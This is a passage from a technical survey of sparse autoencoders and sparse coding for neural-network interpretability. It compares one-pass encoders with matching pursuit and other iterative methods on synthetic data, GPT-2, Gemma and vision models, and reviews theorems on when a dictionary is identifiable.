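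For a rough estimate of ordinary performance, suppose 40 atoms are active at strength 1 in a random dictionary of this size. The interference in each score is then approximately Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.23. With a cutoff of 0.5, about 58 inactive atoms would pass, more than the number of active ones. Computing the encoder rows by ALISTA's rule would lower the standard deviation to 0.21 and the number of false activations to about 31. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 as well would leave one or two false activations and about three missed atoms. Basis pursuit would very probably recover the same code without error. One pass gets close only because every active atom has strength 1 and the cutoff can be set to suit that strength. An atom with a strength of 0.3 would nearly always fall below the 0.7 cutoff.

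In *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) prove that a ReLU layer finds the support with high probability if each encoder row is already close to the true atom. They allow strengths to vary between a minimum and a maximum, but a wider range reduces the number of active atoms their condition permits. If the rows match the atoms exactly and the atoms' coherence is at the Welch bound for d = 768 and n = 4,096, the condition permits ten active atoms when all strengths are equal, but only one when strengths range evenly from 1 to 10, as in the team's simulations. Those simulations used up to 4,096 atoms in 100 dimensions, with at most about two active at a time.

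They also prove that near the true dictionary, the average gradient of the reconstruction loss becomes negligible as the dictionary grows. Training that reaches this neighbourhood should therefore tend to stay there, though the theorem doesn't show that training gets there from a random start. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018) go further in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, proving that gradient descent can recover the true parameters of a sparse coding model, but their proof also requires a suitable starting point.

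None of this contradicts the impossibility theorem, as O'Neill and colleagues explain in their own comparison with the last two papers. The results differ in which codes they cover and what they demand of the output:

| Result | Codes covered | Output required | Active atoms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Every code, any strengths | Exact strengths | Fewer than 2 |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, worst case | Every code, all strengths 1 | Support | About √d |
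| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, random supports | Almost every code, all strengths 1 | Support | Up to the order of d/log n |
| Rangamani and colleagues | Almost every code, limited range of strengths | Support | Fewer than 1/μ |

Recovery in one pass depends most on the atoms' strengths. If every active atom has strength 1, the encoder only has to find the support, and replacing the ReLU with a step function would give the exact code. If strengths vary, a score of 0.4 could come from a weak active atom or from interference with an inactive one, and the encoder has only that score to distinguish them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove that the ReLU's outputs can come within a chosen error δ of the true strengths, but the number of active atoms allowed then falls in proportion to δ², so halving δ cuts that number by three quarters.

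### Experiments with known codes

To measure the gap in practice, O'Neill and colleagues generated 8-dimensional activations from 16 atoms, with 3 active in each. If the atoms are random, the spark condition makes these codes unique. They scored success by the average correlation between true and recovered coefficients, and separated the problem into parts.

In the first experiment, the encoders were trained to predict the true codes. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), here an encoder with an extra hidden layer, reached a correlation about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions and 20 active atoms. In the second experiment, the encoders were given the true dictionary and trained on reconstruction. The MLP again did better, by nearly 10%, and optimising the code separately for each input did best. In both experiments, an encoder with more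 computation beat the one-pass encoder, and dictionary errors could not have affected the comparison.

The third experiment is the closest to real use, because the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. The SAE and the MLP now recovered the codes about equally well, while sparse coding did over 10% better than either. Sparse coding and the MLP also learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one than the SAE's. This suggests that training with a weak encoder makes the dictionary worse. Optimising the codes afterwards with the SAE's dictionary gave little improvement in this experiment.

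The experimental setup may have affected the sizes of these gaps. The third experiment had only 1,024 training examples. The number of active atoms was always the same, and the atoms were uncorrelated. When the team made some atoms much more common than others, sparse coding still led, but by less. The team also drew the strengths from a standard normal distribution, which is negative half the time. A ReLU can't return a negative number, so if the strengths kept their signs, part of the ReLU encoders' error comes from that limit rather than from using a single pass. This would not affect comparisons between an SAE and an MLP with the same final nonlinearity.

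These experiments also used basic SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues left TopK and JumpReLU, which mostly avoid shrinkage, to future work. Their sparse coding method was basic too, and a classical solver they tried later did considerably better. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

### A deeper encoder on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three encoders on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each learned a dictionary of 16,896 atoms from 406 million tokens. The first was the encoder of an ordinary ReLU SAE, the second was an MLP with a hidden layer of 8,448 units, and the third was the LCA, the competitive circuit from the work on V1, which ran 100 steps of inference for each batch.

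They picked 500 features at random from each and had GPT-4o describe every feature based on the ten tokens that activated it most and its direct effect on the model's next-token predictions. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each description to predict which of at least ten new examples activated the feature, and they scored the predictions by F1.

| Encoder | Unexplained variance | Active features | Median F1 |
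|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 6.1% | 36 | About 0.6 |
| MLP | 5.5% | 31 | 0.83 |
| LCA | 7.0% | 19 | About 0.6 |

The MLP reconstructed the activations better with fewer active features, and its features were much easier to describe. This counts against the fear that a stronger encoder would produce features that make no sense to people. But better sparse inference may not explain the improvement. The LCA comes closest to solving the sparse coding problem for each input, yet its features scored no higher than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained the LCA poorly, since they hadn't tuned it for this scale, and they say the MLP's advantage over the SAE is still unexplained.

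The descriptions also came from each feature's strongest activations, where encoders tend to agree, so the test barely covers weak activations. And F1 measures interpretability, not recovery. Separating the encoder's effect from the dictionary's would require comparing encoders on the same atoms, but here each encoder learned its own.

Bricken and colleagues favored a simple encoder because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself can't use. O'Neill and colleagues find this too restrictive, because a single linear map may be a poor match for activations produced by many rounds of computation. But their objection is about how the model produces its variables, while Bricken and colleagues were worried about how later layers read them. A neuron in the next MLP block computes one weighted sum and applies one nonlinearity, much like a row of an SAE encoder.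 If only a deep encoder can separate a variable from interference, that neuron can't, though several layers together might.

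## Matching pursuit and other iterative encoders

An encoder that takes several steps can use its early choices to improve its later ones. Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, subtracts each chosen atom's contribution before scoring the atoms again. It works directly from the dictionary and has no encoder matrix.

### Three greedy methods

Matching pursuit has four steps:

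1. Set every coefficient to zero, and set the residual r, the part of the activation still to be explained, to x.
2. Take the inner product of every atom with r, and pick the atom with the largest.
3. Add that inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtract the same multiple of the atom from r.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, or until r is small enough.

If coefficients may be negative, step 2 compares absolute values.

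For the four atoms from before, D₁ = (1, 0, 0), D₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), D₃ = (0, 0, 1) and D₄ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the activation (2, 0, 1), the scores are 2, 1.6, 1 and 0.8. Matching pursuit therefore selects D₁ at strength 2, which leaves (0, 0, 1). The scores are now 0, 0, 1 and 0.8, so it selects D₃ at strength 1, and nothing is left. Matching pursuit also finds the correct atoms and strengths for (2, 0.6, 0.8), which is 2D₁ + D₄, whereas the compromise encoder rows selected D₂ by mistake.

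Matching pursuit doesn't go back to adjust earlier coefficients, so its errors can persist. For example, the activation (1.6, 1.8, 0.8) is 2D₂ + D₄. Matching pursuit first picks D₂ with a coefficient of 2.36 instead of 2, because D₂'s score includes its overlap with D₄. It then picks D₄ with a coefficient of 0.87 instead of 1. If the method accepts only positive scores, further steps can't lower D₂'s coefficient, and the third step adds a little of D₃, which isn't in the activation.

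Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects the strengths:

1. Start as before.
2. Pick the atom with the largest inner product with r.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the atoms picked so far by least squares.
4. Set r to x − Dz and repeat from step 2.

In the example, the refit gives exactly 2 and 1. After each refit, the residual is orthogonal to every atom picked so far, so the method never picks the same one twice. But the method must solve a least-squares problem at every step, and the usual exact solvers run poorly on GPUs and similar chips used to train neural networks.

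Gradient pursuit replaces the exact refit with a cheaper one:

1. Start as before.
2. Pick the atom with the largest inner product with r, and add it to the active set.
3. Use the inner products of r with the atoms in the active set as a direction, and move their coefficients along it by the distance that reduces the error most.
4. Set any negative coefficients to zero, recompute r and repeat from step 2.

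Step 2 has already computed the inner products that step 3 needs. The drawback is that corrections come late. In the example, the first two steps give the same coefficients as matching pursuit, and only the third lowers D₂ from 2.36 to 2.05.

### When the first choice is wrong

The same dictionary can also lead all three methods to pick the wrong atoms. The activation (1, 0.6, 0.8) is D₁ + D₄, each at strength 1. The scores are 1, 1.16, 0.8 and 1, so the methods first pick D₂, which is inactive. The residual is then (0.072, −0.096, 0.8), so they next pick D₃, which is also inactive. After two steps the code contains neither D₁ nor D₄, yet it explains 99.3% of the activation's squared length.

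Refitting doesn't help, because D₂ and D₃ are orthogonal and so already have their best coefficients. In a third step, orthogonal matching pursuit adds D₁ and reaches zero error with the code (0.2, 1, 0.8, 0), while the true code is (1, 0, 0, 1). The L1 penalty is also the same for both codes, since each set of coefficients adds up to 2.

Tropp's *Greed is Good* (2004) gives a condition that rules out such mistakes. Fix the set S of active atoms. For each inactive atom, find the combination of active atoms that comes closest to it, and add up the absolute values of the weights. If every such sum is below 1, orthogonal matching pursuit finds every code with support S, whatever the strengths. In symbols, the exact recovery condition is

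max over inactive j of ‖D_S⁺Dⱼ‖₁ < 1

where D_S contains the active atoms and its pseudo-inverse D_S⁺ produces the least-squares weights.

The proof works by induction. As long as r is a combination of active atoms, an inactive atom's score is a weighted sum of the active atoms' scores, with the weights that best approximate the inactive atom as a combination of active ones. If the absolute values of these weights sum to less than 1, the inactive atom scores less than the best active one. The method therefore picks an active atom, the new residual is again a combination of active atoms, and the argument repeats until the method has found all k.

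When D₁ and D₃ are active, the closest combination to D₂ is 0.8D₁ and the closest to D₄ is 0.8D₃, so the condition holds. When D₁ and D₄ are active, the weights for D₂ are 0.8 and 0.36, which add up to 1.16, so the condition fails. The method then goes wrong at some strengths but may still work at others. Here it picks D₂ first when D₄ is between 0.56 and 1.25 times as strong as D₁. In the earlier example, 2D₁ + D₄, the ratio was 0.5, so the method did not make this mistake.

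Tropp proved that the same condition guarantees success for basis pursuit. He also gave a way to cover every support of a given size at once, using the cumulative coherence mentioned earlier, which he called the Babel function. Its value μ₁(m) is the largest total overlap, in absolute value, between one atom and m others. The recovery condition holds for every set of k atoms if

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1

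No overlap exceeds the coherence μ, so this test covers every case that the Donoho–Elad bound covers. For the four atoms, μ₁(1) is 0.8 and μ₁(2) is 1.16, so the test guarantees recovery only when one atom is active.

### Replacing a trained encoder

The stronger solver in the Google DeepMind experiments described earlier was gradient pursuit with non-negative coefficients. The team used it to judge a dictionary separately from the encoder trained with it. They replaced the activations of a one-layer language model with reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. At a given number of active features, gradient pursuit generally preserved the predictions better than the SAE encoders. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly with the same solver, so the solver alone can't explain the good scores.

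The best dictionary came from the SAE with about 100 active features. Even when limited to 20 active features, it did better than a dictionary trained for 20. The team reached a similar conclusion when they kept only the largest activations from the ordinary encoder instead of using gradient pursuit. Other layers and larger models gave similar results. The best dictionary may therefore come from training with more active features than a researcher wants to read.

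The comparison between encoders is harder to interpret because SAE encoders often produce many tiny activations, which raise the count of active features without improving the reconstruction much. This makes gradient pursuit look better at equal sparsity. The two methods tended to choose different features. The team inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but did not recommend gradient pursuit as a replacement without a more detailed study.

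Speed is another obstacle. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that orthogonal matching pursuit ran about 11,000 times slower than an ordinary SAE's trained encoder.

### Training a dictionary through matching pursuit

Google DeepMind's team used a dictionary learned by an SAE. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead trained the dictionary through matching pursuit. Their MP-SAE subtracts a learned offset from the activation, runs the greedy steps, and adjusts the atoms to reduce the final squared error. It has no separate encoder matrix. Since no step can raise the error, a user can run more or fewer steps than in training. On activations from the image model DINOv2, the error kept falling with more steps, whereas TopK SAEs could get worse when k differed from its training value.

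Costa and colleagues designed MP-SAE for concepts that form a hierarchy, such as "dog" and "golden retriever". They call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if atoms at different levels are orthogonal, while atoms at the same level may overlap. The idea comes from work by Park and colleagues, who found that language models tend to represent parent and child concepts in orthogonal subspaces.

Matching pursuit seems to suit this structure because each step subtracts (D·r)D, the part of the residual r that lies along the chosen atom D, and so leaves a residual orthogonal to D. This favours conditional orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it, because the next atom need not be orthogonal to the last one. In the example 2D₂ + D₄, the method correctly picks D₂ and then D₄, which overlap by 0.36.

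#### The tree of 20 concepts

To test the idea, the team made artificial data from 20 directions in 20 dimensions, arranged as 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Exactly one parent was active at a time, along with at most one of its children, so every activation had one or two active atoms. They varied how much directions at the same level overlapped, and compared MP-SAE with three designs:

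- an ordinary ReLU SAE
- BatchTopK, a TopK SAE that fixes the average number of active features across a batch instead of the number for each input
- a Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone

With no overlap, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the parent's direction into the child's atom, which is the absorption described earlier. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this, but made siblings point partly away from each other. MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and the codes exactly, both with no overlap and at an overlap of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the overlaps only in part. At 0.9 every design did poorly, and MP-SAE kept the levels separate but lost the overlaps within them.

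This is good evidence about training, but it doesn't show that a one-pass encoder can't represent a hierarchy. The 20 directions are linearly independent in 20 dimensions, so the inverse of the dictionary matrix would recover every coefficient exactly. The one-pass SAEs' encoders could have computed the right codes, but they didn't learn to in training. MP-SAE's failure at 0.9 also comes from training. Tropp's sum for an inactive atom in this tree never exceeds the overlap, so the greedy method would have found every code with the true dictionary.

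#### Vision models and the Babel function

Costa and colleagues then trained SAEs on the final layers of four image models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), with 25 atoms per dimension. With similar numbers of active features, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other designs on all four models.

Over the whole dictionary, MP-SAE had higher Babel function values than the other SAEs, so its atoms overlapped more. Among atoms active together, its values were lower. The same pattern appeared on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. A one-pass SAE needs its atoms to be nearly orthogonal in general, while MP-SAE can keep several similar atoms as long as it rarely uses them for the same input.

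But the lower interference among active atoms is partly automatic. After matching pursuit picks an atom, any atom that overlaps with it by 0.95 can score at most 0.31 times the length of the residual on the next step. Low interference also doesn't show that the atoms are right. In the failed example, D₂ and D₃ were orthogonal, and neither was active. Tropp's condition depends on how the active atoms overlap with the inactive ones, and it is harder to satisfy when the dictionary has many similar atoms.

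*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, cites a result by Peotta and Vandergheynst that matching pursuit can still find the active atoms in a highly coherent dictionary if the large overlaps stay within small groups of atoms. A high Babel value doesn't show whether the overlaps are grouped this way.

### Does it reach features that a linear encoder can't?

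Costa and colleagues argue that MP-SAE finds features that no linear map can read from the activation. From the second step on, the residual depends on which atoms the encoder has already chosen, so a later coefficient is not a fixed linear function of x. They suggest that such features may account for some of the activation that ordinary SAEs fail to explain, and they treat MP-SAE's better reconstruction as indirect evidence.

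Nonlinear inference can do things that a one-pass encoder can't. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove this for variables that are either on or off, with Gaussian noise added to the activation. If a variable's atom partly overlaps with another, no single weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity can give the exact probability that the variable is on. Their result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, where each feature also depends on the other features' scores.

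However, both this theorem and the amortisation-gap theorem concern ordinary atoms in superposition, which add linearly and need no hierarchy. An iterative encoder may therefore do better simply because it handles interference better, so its success is weak evidence for a new kind of feature.

The team's most interesting evidence comes from models that represent images and captions in one shared space. Most features learned by ordinary SAEs responded only to images or only to captions. MP-SAE learned many that responded to both, perhaps because its early steps remove what is specific to images or to captions and leave the shared content. But the team's score compares a feature's average activation on images with its average on captions, so a feature that responds to unrelated leftover content in both would also score as shared.

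A sequential encoder may also impose the hierarchy it appears to reveal. In the companion paper, MP-SAE reconstructed handwritten digits by first choosing atoms that looked like whole digits and then adding pen strokes. A greedy method always takes the largest contribution first, so a coarse-to-fine order would appear even if the data had no levels. The order of selection can't fully explain this result, since the other SAEs, except for the ReLU one, learned mostly strokes and few whole digits. The encoder therefore also affected which atoms were learned, much as the choice of penalty did in the models of V1. Training MP-SAE on data without a hierarchy would show how much structure the encoder adds.

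Costa and colleagues present MP-SAE as a tool for one kind of structure, not as a generally superior SAE. They acknowledge that its assumptions may be a poor fit for flat, entangled or categorical concepts, and that a greedy method may be brittle under extreme noise.

### Larger tests with known features

The tree experiment used as many atoms as concepts and had no superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested MP-SAE under much harder conditions, with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. Most features belonged to hierarchies, and many were correlated. The SAEs had only 4,096 atoms, because a language model probably has more variables than any SAE has atoms.

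MP-SAE again reconstructed the activations best, but it was poor at matching the true directions and detecting when features were active. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, despite poor reconstruction. The pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the hierarchy, so MP-SAE didn't have the advantage on hierarchical data that the tree experiment suggests.

They then changed the number of dimensions to vary the amount of superposition. With more superposition, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, as expected. MP-SAE explained more of it but recovered the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAE exploits accidental overlaps between features. Some atom will usually match part of what remains, and subtracting it lowers the error whether or not its variable is present. The earlier example with D₂ and D₃ failed in the same way on a smaller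 scale.

Their benchmark is also relevant to the claim about linear access. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. So even with hierarchy and superposition, a single weighted sum and a cutoff could recover nearly all of the information about whether each of these features was active. The SAEs lacked a way to find the right weights without labels. The classifiers did not estimate the features' exact strengths, which is a harder task.

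### Results on language models

In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained MP-SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with about 32,000 atoms and an average of 85 or 265 active features. The MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but they showed more absorption and did worse at sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few features are enough to classify texts.

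The extra absorption makes sense for a greedy encoder. When "blue" and "circle" are both active at strength 1, the "blue circle" atom from the earlier example scores 1.41, while the "blue" and "circle" atoms each score 1. Matching pursuit picks "blue circle" first and finishes in one step, leaving the remaining steps to reduce other errors. In the tree experiment, MP-SAE could continue until almost no error remained, so saving steps mattered less.

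Training an MP-SAE took about 24 hours, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE, because every greedy step takes as much compute as a full encoder pass. Chanin trained only a few SAEs and doesn't call the analysis rigorous, but advises against MP-SAEs as a first choice for interpreting language models.

Choi and colleagues found a similar split in 2026. Among seven methods, MP-SAE had the best probing scores on both image models when the probe used five features per task. It had the worst scores on both language models, whether the probe used one feature or five. This makes the original vision results more credible but gives little reason to expect MP-SAE to do as well on text.

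Other researchers have kept parts of the method. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds a dictionary out of activations, adding those that matching pursuit approximates worst with the atoms already in the dictionary. This takes about 1% of the time and data that an SAE needs, and it worked on Llama-3.1 405B with a single consumer GPU, though the reconstructions are generally worse than an SAE's. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) keeps only the first greedy step and applies it to all atoms at once. It takes as little compute as a TopK SAE, but it gives up the residual, which removed D₂ in the first example.

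### Iterative encoders that revise their choices

A greedy method keeps every atom it picks, but other iterative encoders can drop one later. Choi and colleagues solve the L1 problem separately for each input during training and then refit the coefficients. On the language model Pythia-160M, training without the refit left 9,767 of 12,288 atoms permanently inactive and explained 69% of the variance, while training with it left none inactive and explained 92%. But thousands of atoms were near-duplicates until the team also penalised similar atoms for being active together. Even then, probing scores on language models were only about as good as those of one-pass SAEs.

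Vafaii and colleagues report larger gains with BeFOND. It gives every atom a probability of being active and updates all the probabilities together over ten steps. As in the LCA, an atom is less likely to be active when other active atoms already explain what it matches. On artificial data, removing this competition made the learned dictionary worse, especially when the true directions overlapped strongly.

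On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND with 524,288 atoms scored 0.827 on a benchmark that measures whether editing features changes a chosen attribute and leaves others alone. The best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data scored 0.748. In probing with a single feature, BeFOND's accuracy was 0.789, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE.

BeFOND also changes how the dictionary is trained, making larger corrections for rare features, so the gain may not come from the encoder. Another iterative method in the same comparison, which trained its dictionary with a standard optimiser, scored 0.685 and 0.751 on the two tests, below the one-pass SAEs on both.

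## When the data fix the dictionary

On some data, MP-SAE reconstructed activations better than other SAEs but recovered the true directions less well. This can happen when several dictionaries fit the same activations. Renumbering the atoms, or reversing an atom together with the sign of its coefficients, is harmless because it gives the same description. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the assumptions rule out all other changes.

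The assumptions must include a limit on the number of atoms. Without this limit, a dictionary could have a separate atom for every activation, and each code would use only one atom.

### Atoms as intersections

If each activation uses only one of a dictionary's n atoms, the activations lie on n lines through the origin, one along each atom. One activation on each line is enough to rule out any dictionary of n atoms along different lines that also uses one atom per activation.

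With two active atoms, activations that use the same two atoms lie in a plane. Infinitely many pairs of directions span that plane, so the plane alone doesn't identify the atoms. But activations that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, those that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another, and the two planes meet only along atom 1. With k active atoms, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces, and each atom is the line where the subspaces that contain it meet. The data must therefore have enough activations in each subspace to determine it, and enough different subspaces to isolate each atom.

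Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved an early theorem of this kind. It allows more atoms than dimensions if the spark is above 2k. Every possible set of k atoms must be the support of at least k + 1 activations, which means about 10⁹⁸ activations for 4,096 atoms with 40 active. The theorem also guarantees uniqueness only among dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition.

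*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removed the restriction on rival dictionaries. If the codes are random and each support has k + 1 of them, then with probability one, any set of n atoms that reconstructs each activation using at most k of them is the true set. The theorem doesn't show that any particular algorithm will find it.

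Hillar and Sommer also illustrate that a correct dictionary can look meaningless. They took patches of photographs, halved the number of dimensions with a random matrix, and applied sparse coding to the result. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches gave the familiar edge-like patterns. It may therefore be possible to learn what a variable means from when it is active, even if its direction is uninformative.

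No real dataset contains 10⁹⁶ supports. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that far fewer are enough. For each atom, the supports that contain it must have no other atom in common. With 4,096 atoms and k = 64, one can arrange the atoms in a 64 by 64 grid and use the rows and columns as supports. Each row shares exactly one atom with each column, so these 128 supports meet the condition for all 4,096 atoms.

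The theorem also tolerates noise, and the error in the atoms grows in proportion to the noise. It replaces the spark condition with a weaker one that applies only to atoms from supports that occur in the data. The proof still requires an enormous number of activations in each support, though in small simulations a small fraction of that was usually enough.

### From a unique answer to an algorithm

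A unique answer can still be hard to find. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied both when the answer is unique and how to find it, for dictionaries with the same number of atoms as dimensions. They assumed that there was no noise and that each coefficient was nonzero independently with the same probability.

They look at one variable across all activations, rather than all variables in one activation. Because the dictionary is invertible, each variable's list of values is a weighted sum of the lists for the coordinates of x. A mixture of two variables is nonzero almost wherever either one is, so the sparsest weighted sums are the variables themselves. This makes the answer unique with on the order of n log n activations, or about 34,000 for n = 4,096, ignoring the constant.

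To find the answer efficiently, they replaced the count of nonzero values with the sum of absolute values and solved a series of linear programs. This algorithm is guaranteed to work only up to about √n active atoms, and the guarantee requires on the order of n² log² n activations, or about 1.2 billion here, again without the constant. Somewhat above √n active atoms, algorithms of this type provably fail, although the answer is still unique.

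The argument doesn't extend to superposition, because when there are more atoms than dimensions, no weighted sum of the coordinates equals a single variable on every input. The same obstacle appears in the amortisation-gap theorem.

Common heuristics can fail too. In simulations with 10 to 60 atoms, Spielman and colleagues gave K-SVD and another standard method five random starts each. Both methods could still get stuck on a wrong dictionary, even when the codes were quite sparse.

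Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, proved that alternating between estimating the codes and updating the dictionary can recover the true dictionary when n exceeds d by a constant factor. If the true codes were known, the reconstruction error would be a convex function of the dictionary, and gradient descent would reach the minimum. The algorithm has only estimated codes, but if its dictionary starts close enough to the true one, they are accurate enough that each step moves the atoms in roughly the right direction. A separate procedure finds a suitable starting dictionary, even when n is unknown.

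The guarantee requires low coherence μ and at most a small constant times 1/(μ log d) active atoms. If the constant is 1, the limit is less than five active atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, even at the lowest possible coherence. Training can still succeed beyond this limit, as it did in Choi and colleagues' test with 60 active atoms.

| Result | Can n exceed d? | Supports in the data | Limit on active atoms | Activations | Must n be known? |
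|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | Yes | Every possible one | Below half the spark | k + 1 per support | Yes |
| Hillar and Sommer | Yes | Every possible one | Below half the spark | k + 1 random ones per support | Yes |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | Yes | Enough to isolate each atom | Atoms from any two supports in the data must be independent | Far more per support | No, but extra atoms weaken the result |
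| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | No | Random and independent | A constant fraction of n | Order n log n | Yes, n = d |
| Spielman and colleagues, algorithm | No | Random and independent | Order √n | Order n² log² n | Yes, n = d |
| Arora and colleagues, algorithm | Yes | Random, with every pair about as common as chance predicts | Order 1/(μ log d) | Order nk per step, times logarithms | No |

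### A variable that never occurs alone

Suppose a variable c occurs only when p does, as "poodle" occurs only with "dog". Their directions are at right angles, and each variable has strength 1 when active. Out of 100 activations with p, 30 also have c.

The true dictionary needs 130 nonzero coefficients for these activations. If an atom along p + c replaces the one for c, the 70 activations without c still use p, and the other 30 use only the new atom. The reconstruction is still exact, but the number of nonzero coefficients falls to 100, and the sum of their absolute values falls from 130 to about 112. The wrong dictionary is therefore sparser by both measures, and more data or a better optimiser would only make training more certain to find it.

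This is the absorption seen earlier with "blue circle", and here it leaves a general "dog" feature inactive on every poodle.

The example violates the conditions of all these theorems. Every support that contains c also contains p, so the supports never isolate c. Arora and colleagues require each pair of atoms to occur together about as often as they would by chance. With 40 of 4,096 atoms active, c and p occur together about 100 times as often as they would by chance.

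Garfinkle and Hillar suggest checking whether a learned dictionary and its codes satisfy their conditions, which would prove that the solution is unique. The absorbed dictionary would pass. It uses one atom per activation, and no other pair of atoms can do that here, so the check would be correct. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the model's own variables to be the sparsest description.

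Absorption might still happen if c (poodle) occasionally occurs without p (dog). The absorbed dictionary needs two active atoms to rebuild c alone, because it has to subtract p from its new atom. If strengths are always 1 and coefficients may be negative, absorption still gives the lower count of active atoms as long as fewer than half of c's occurrences are without p. If sparsity is measured by the sum of absolute values instead, that threshold drops to about 29%. An SAE with non-negative codes can't subtract p, so absorption would make its codes sparser but cause a reconstruction error on inputs where c occurs without p.

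The true dictionary has an advantage when feature strengths vary. If the strengths of p and c vary independently, an exact code for both together needs two atoms in either dictionary, so even rare cases of c alone make the true dictionary's codes sparser on average. The uniqueness theorems require varied strengths for this reason. But an SAE doesn't have to reconstruct exactly, so it may not learn c if the strengths vary only a little.

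A composite atom can match a real variable. Klindt and colleagues point out that the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum whether the scene contains a blue triangle and a red square or a red triangle and a blue square. A network that distinguishes these scenes must represent something more than the four separate variables, such as "blue triangle". Sparsity alone can't show whether a "blue triangle" atom matches a real variable or results from absorption.

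### Two variables that always occur together

If a and b always occur together but their strengths vary independently, the activations spread over part of a plane. When coefficients may be negative, any two directions that span the plane can rebuild these activations exactly with two active atoms, so the number of active atoms doesn't distinguish one pair from another.

Non-negative codes limit the choice of atoms, because all the activations must then lie between the two. A penalty on the sum of coefficients selects the narrowest such pair. If each strength can fall close to zero while the other stays large, that pair is a and b. But if both strengths range from 1 to 2, the activations lie between 2a + b and a + 2b, and the penalty selects those mixtures instead.

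The data may still contain enough information to separate a and b. Independent component analysis can use the independence of their strengths, as long as the strengths aren't Gaussian. The SAE loss doesn't directly use this independence.

### The wrong number of atoms

Nobody knows how many variables a language model has, so researchers choose n mainly to fit their budget. With too few atoms, an SAE mixes correlated variables, which is the hedging described earlier. With too many, it can replace a variable with several more specific ones, called feature splitting. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can do this and still score well on common evaluations.

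Suppose every activation has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, all in orthogonal directions, with independent strengths between 0.8 and 1.2. There are then n = 20 variables, with k = 2 active at a time. They satisfy the condition on supports, because the supports that contain "blue" have only "blue" in common, so enough data fix the dictionary.

With 100 atoms, an SAE can instead have one atom for each combination. A single active atom then explains 99.3% of the squared length on average. "Blue" is split into ten features, one for each shape, and no single feature is active on all blue things. The larger dictionary looks better unless the researcher values the last 0.7% more than halving the number of active atoms.

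Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem limits how many true atoms a learned dictionary can miss when it has extra atoms. If each of the n true atoms occurs in r supports and the learned dictionary has m atoms, it must contain at least n − (r − 1)(m − n) of the true ones. This assumes that the learned codes reconstruct the data within the allowed error, with at most k active atoms. In the colour example r is 10, so one extra atom reduces the guarantee from 20 true atoms to 11, two reduce it to 2, and three remove it.

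The grid of 4,096 atoms does better because each atom occurs in only two supports. With 100 extra atoms, the theorem still guarantees recovery of 3,996 true atoms. But isolating an atom takes at least two supports when k is above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing once the dictionary is twice the true size.

### The wrong number of active atoms

Setting k too low changes the atoms as well as the codes. Suppose a and b are orthogonal variables of strength 1, and that a alone, b alone and both together are equally common. The true dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly with k = 2, but with k = 1 it leaves 25% of the squared length unexplained, because only one variable can be coded when both are active.

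The best dictionary for k = 1 leaves only 9.5% unexplained. It keeps one atom along b and tilts the other 32 degrees from a towards b, so that the tilted atom can represent both a alone and the two together. A feature that looks like a would then be partly b, and raising k after training wouldn't correct the tilt. This may help explain why Google DeepMind's best dictionary came from an SAE trained with many active features.

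Setting k too high causes a different problem. Suppose a and b never occur together, but a TopK SAE has k = 2. The loss doesn't reward leaving the second atom unused. Any two atoms in the plane that enclose a and b between them can reconstruct the data perfectly, so minimizing reconstruction loss doesn't single out the true pair. An L1 penalty would still favor a and b, because they give the smallest sum of coefficients.

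### Theories written for SAEs

The classical theorems assume that activations are sparse sums. Klindt and colleagues try to explain why a network would produce such activations. They first use the theorem mentioned earlier about networks trained to classify, which gives the variables up to a linear map. They then use compressed sensing and dictionary learning to undo that map.

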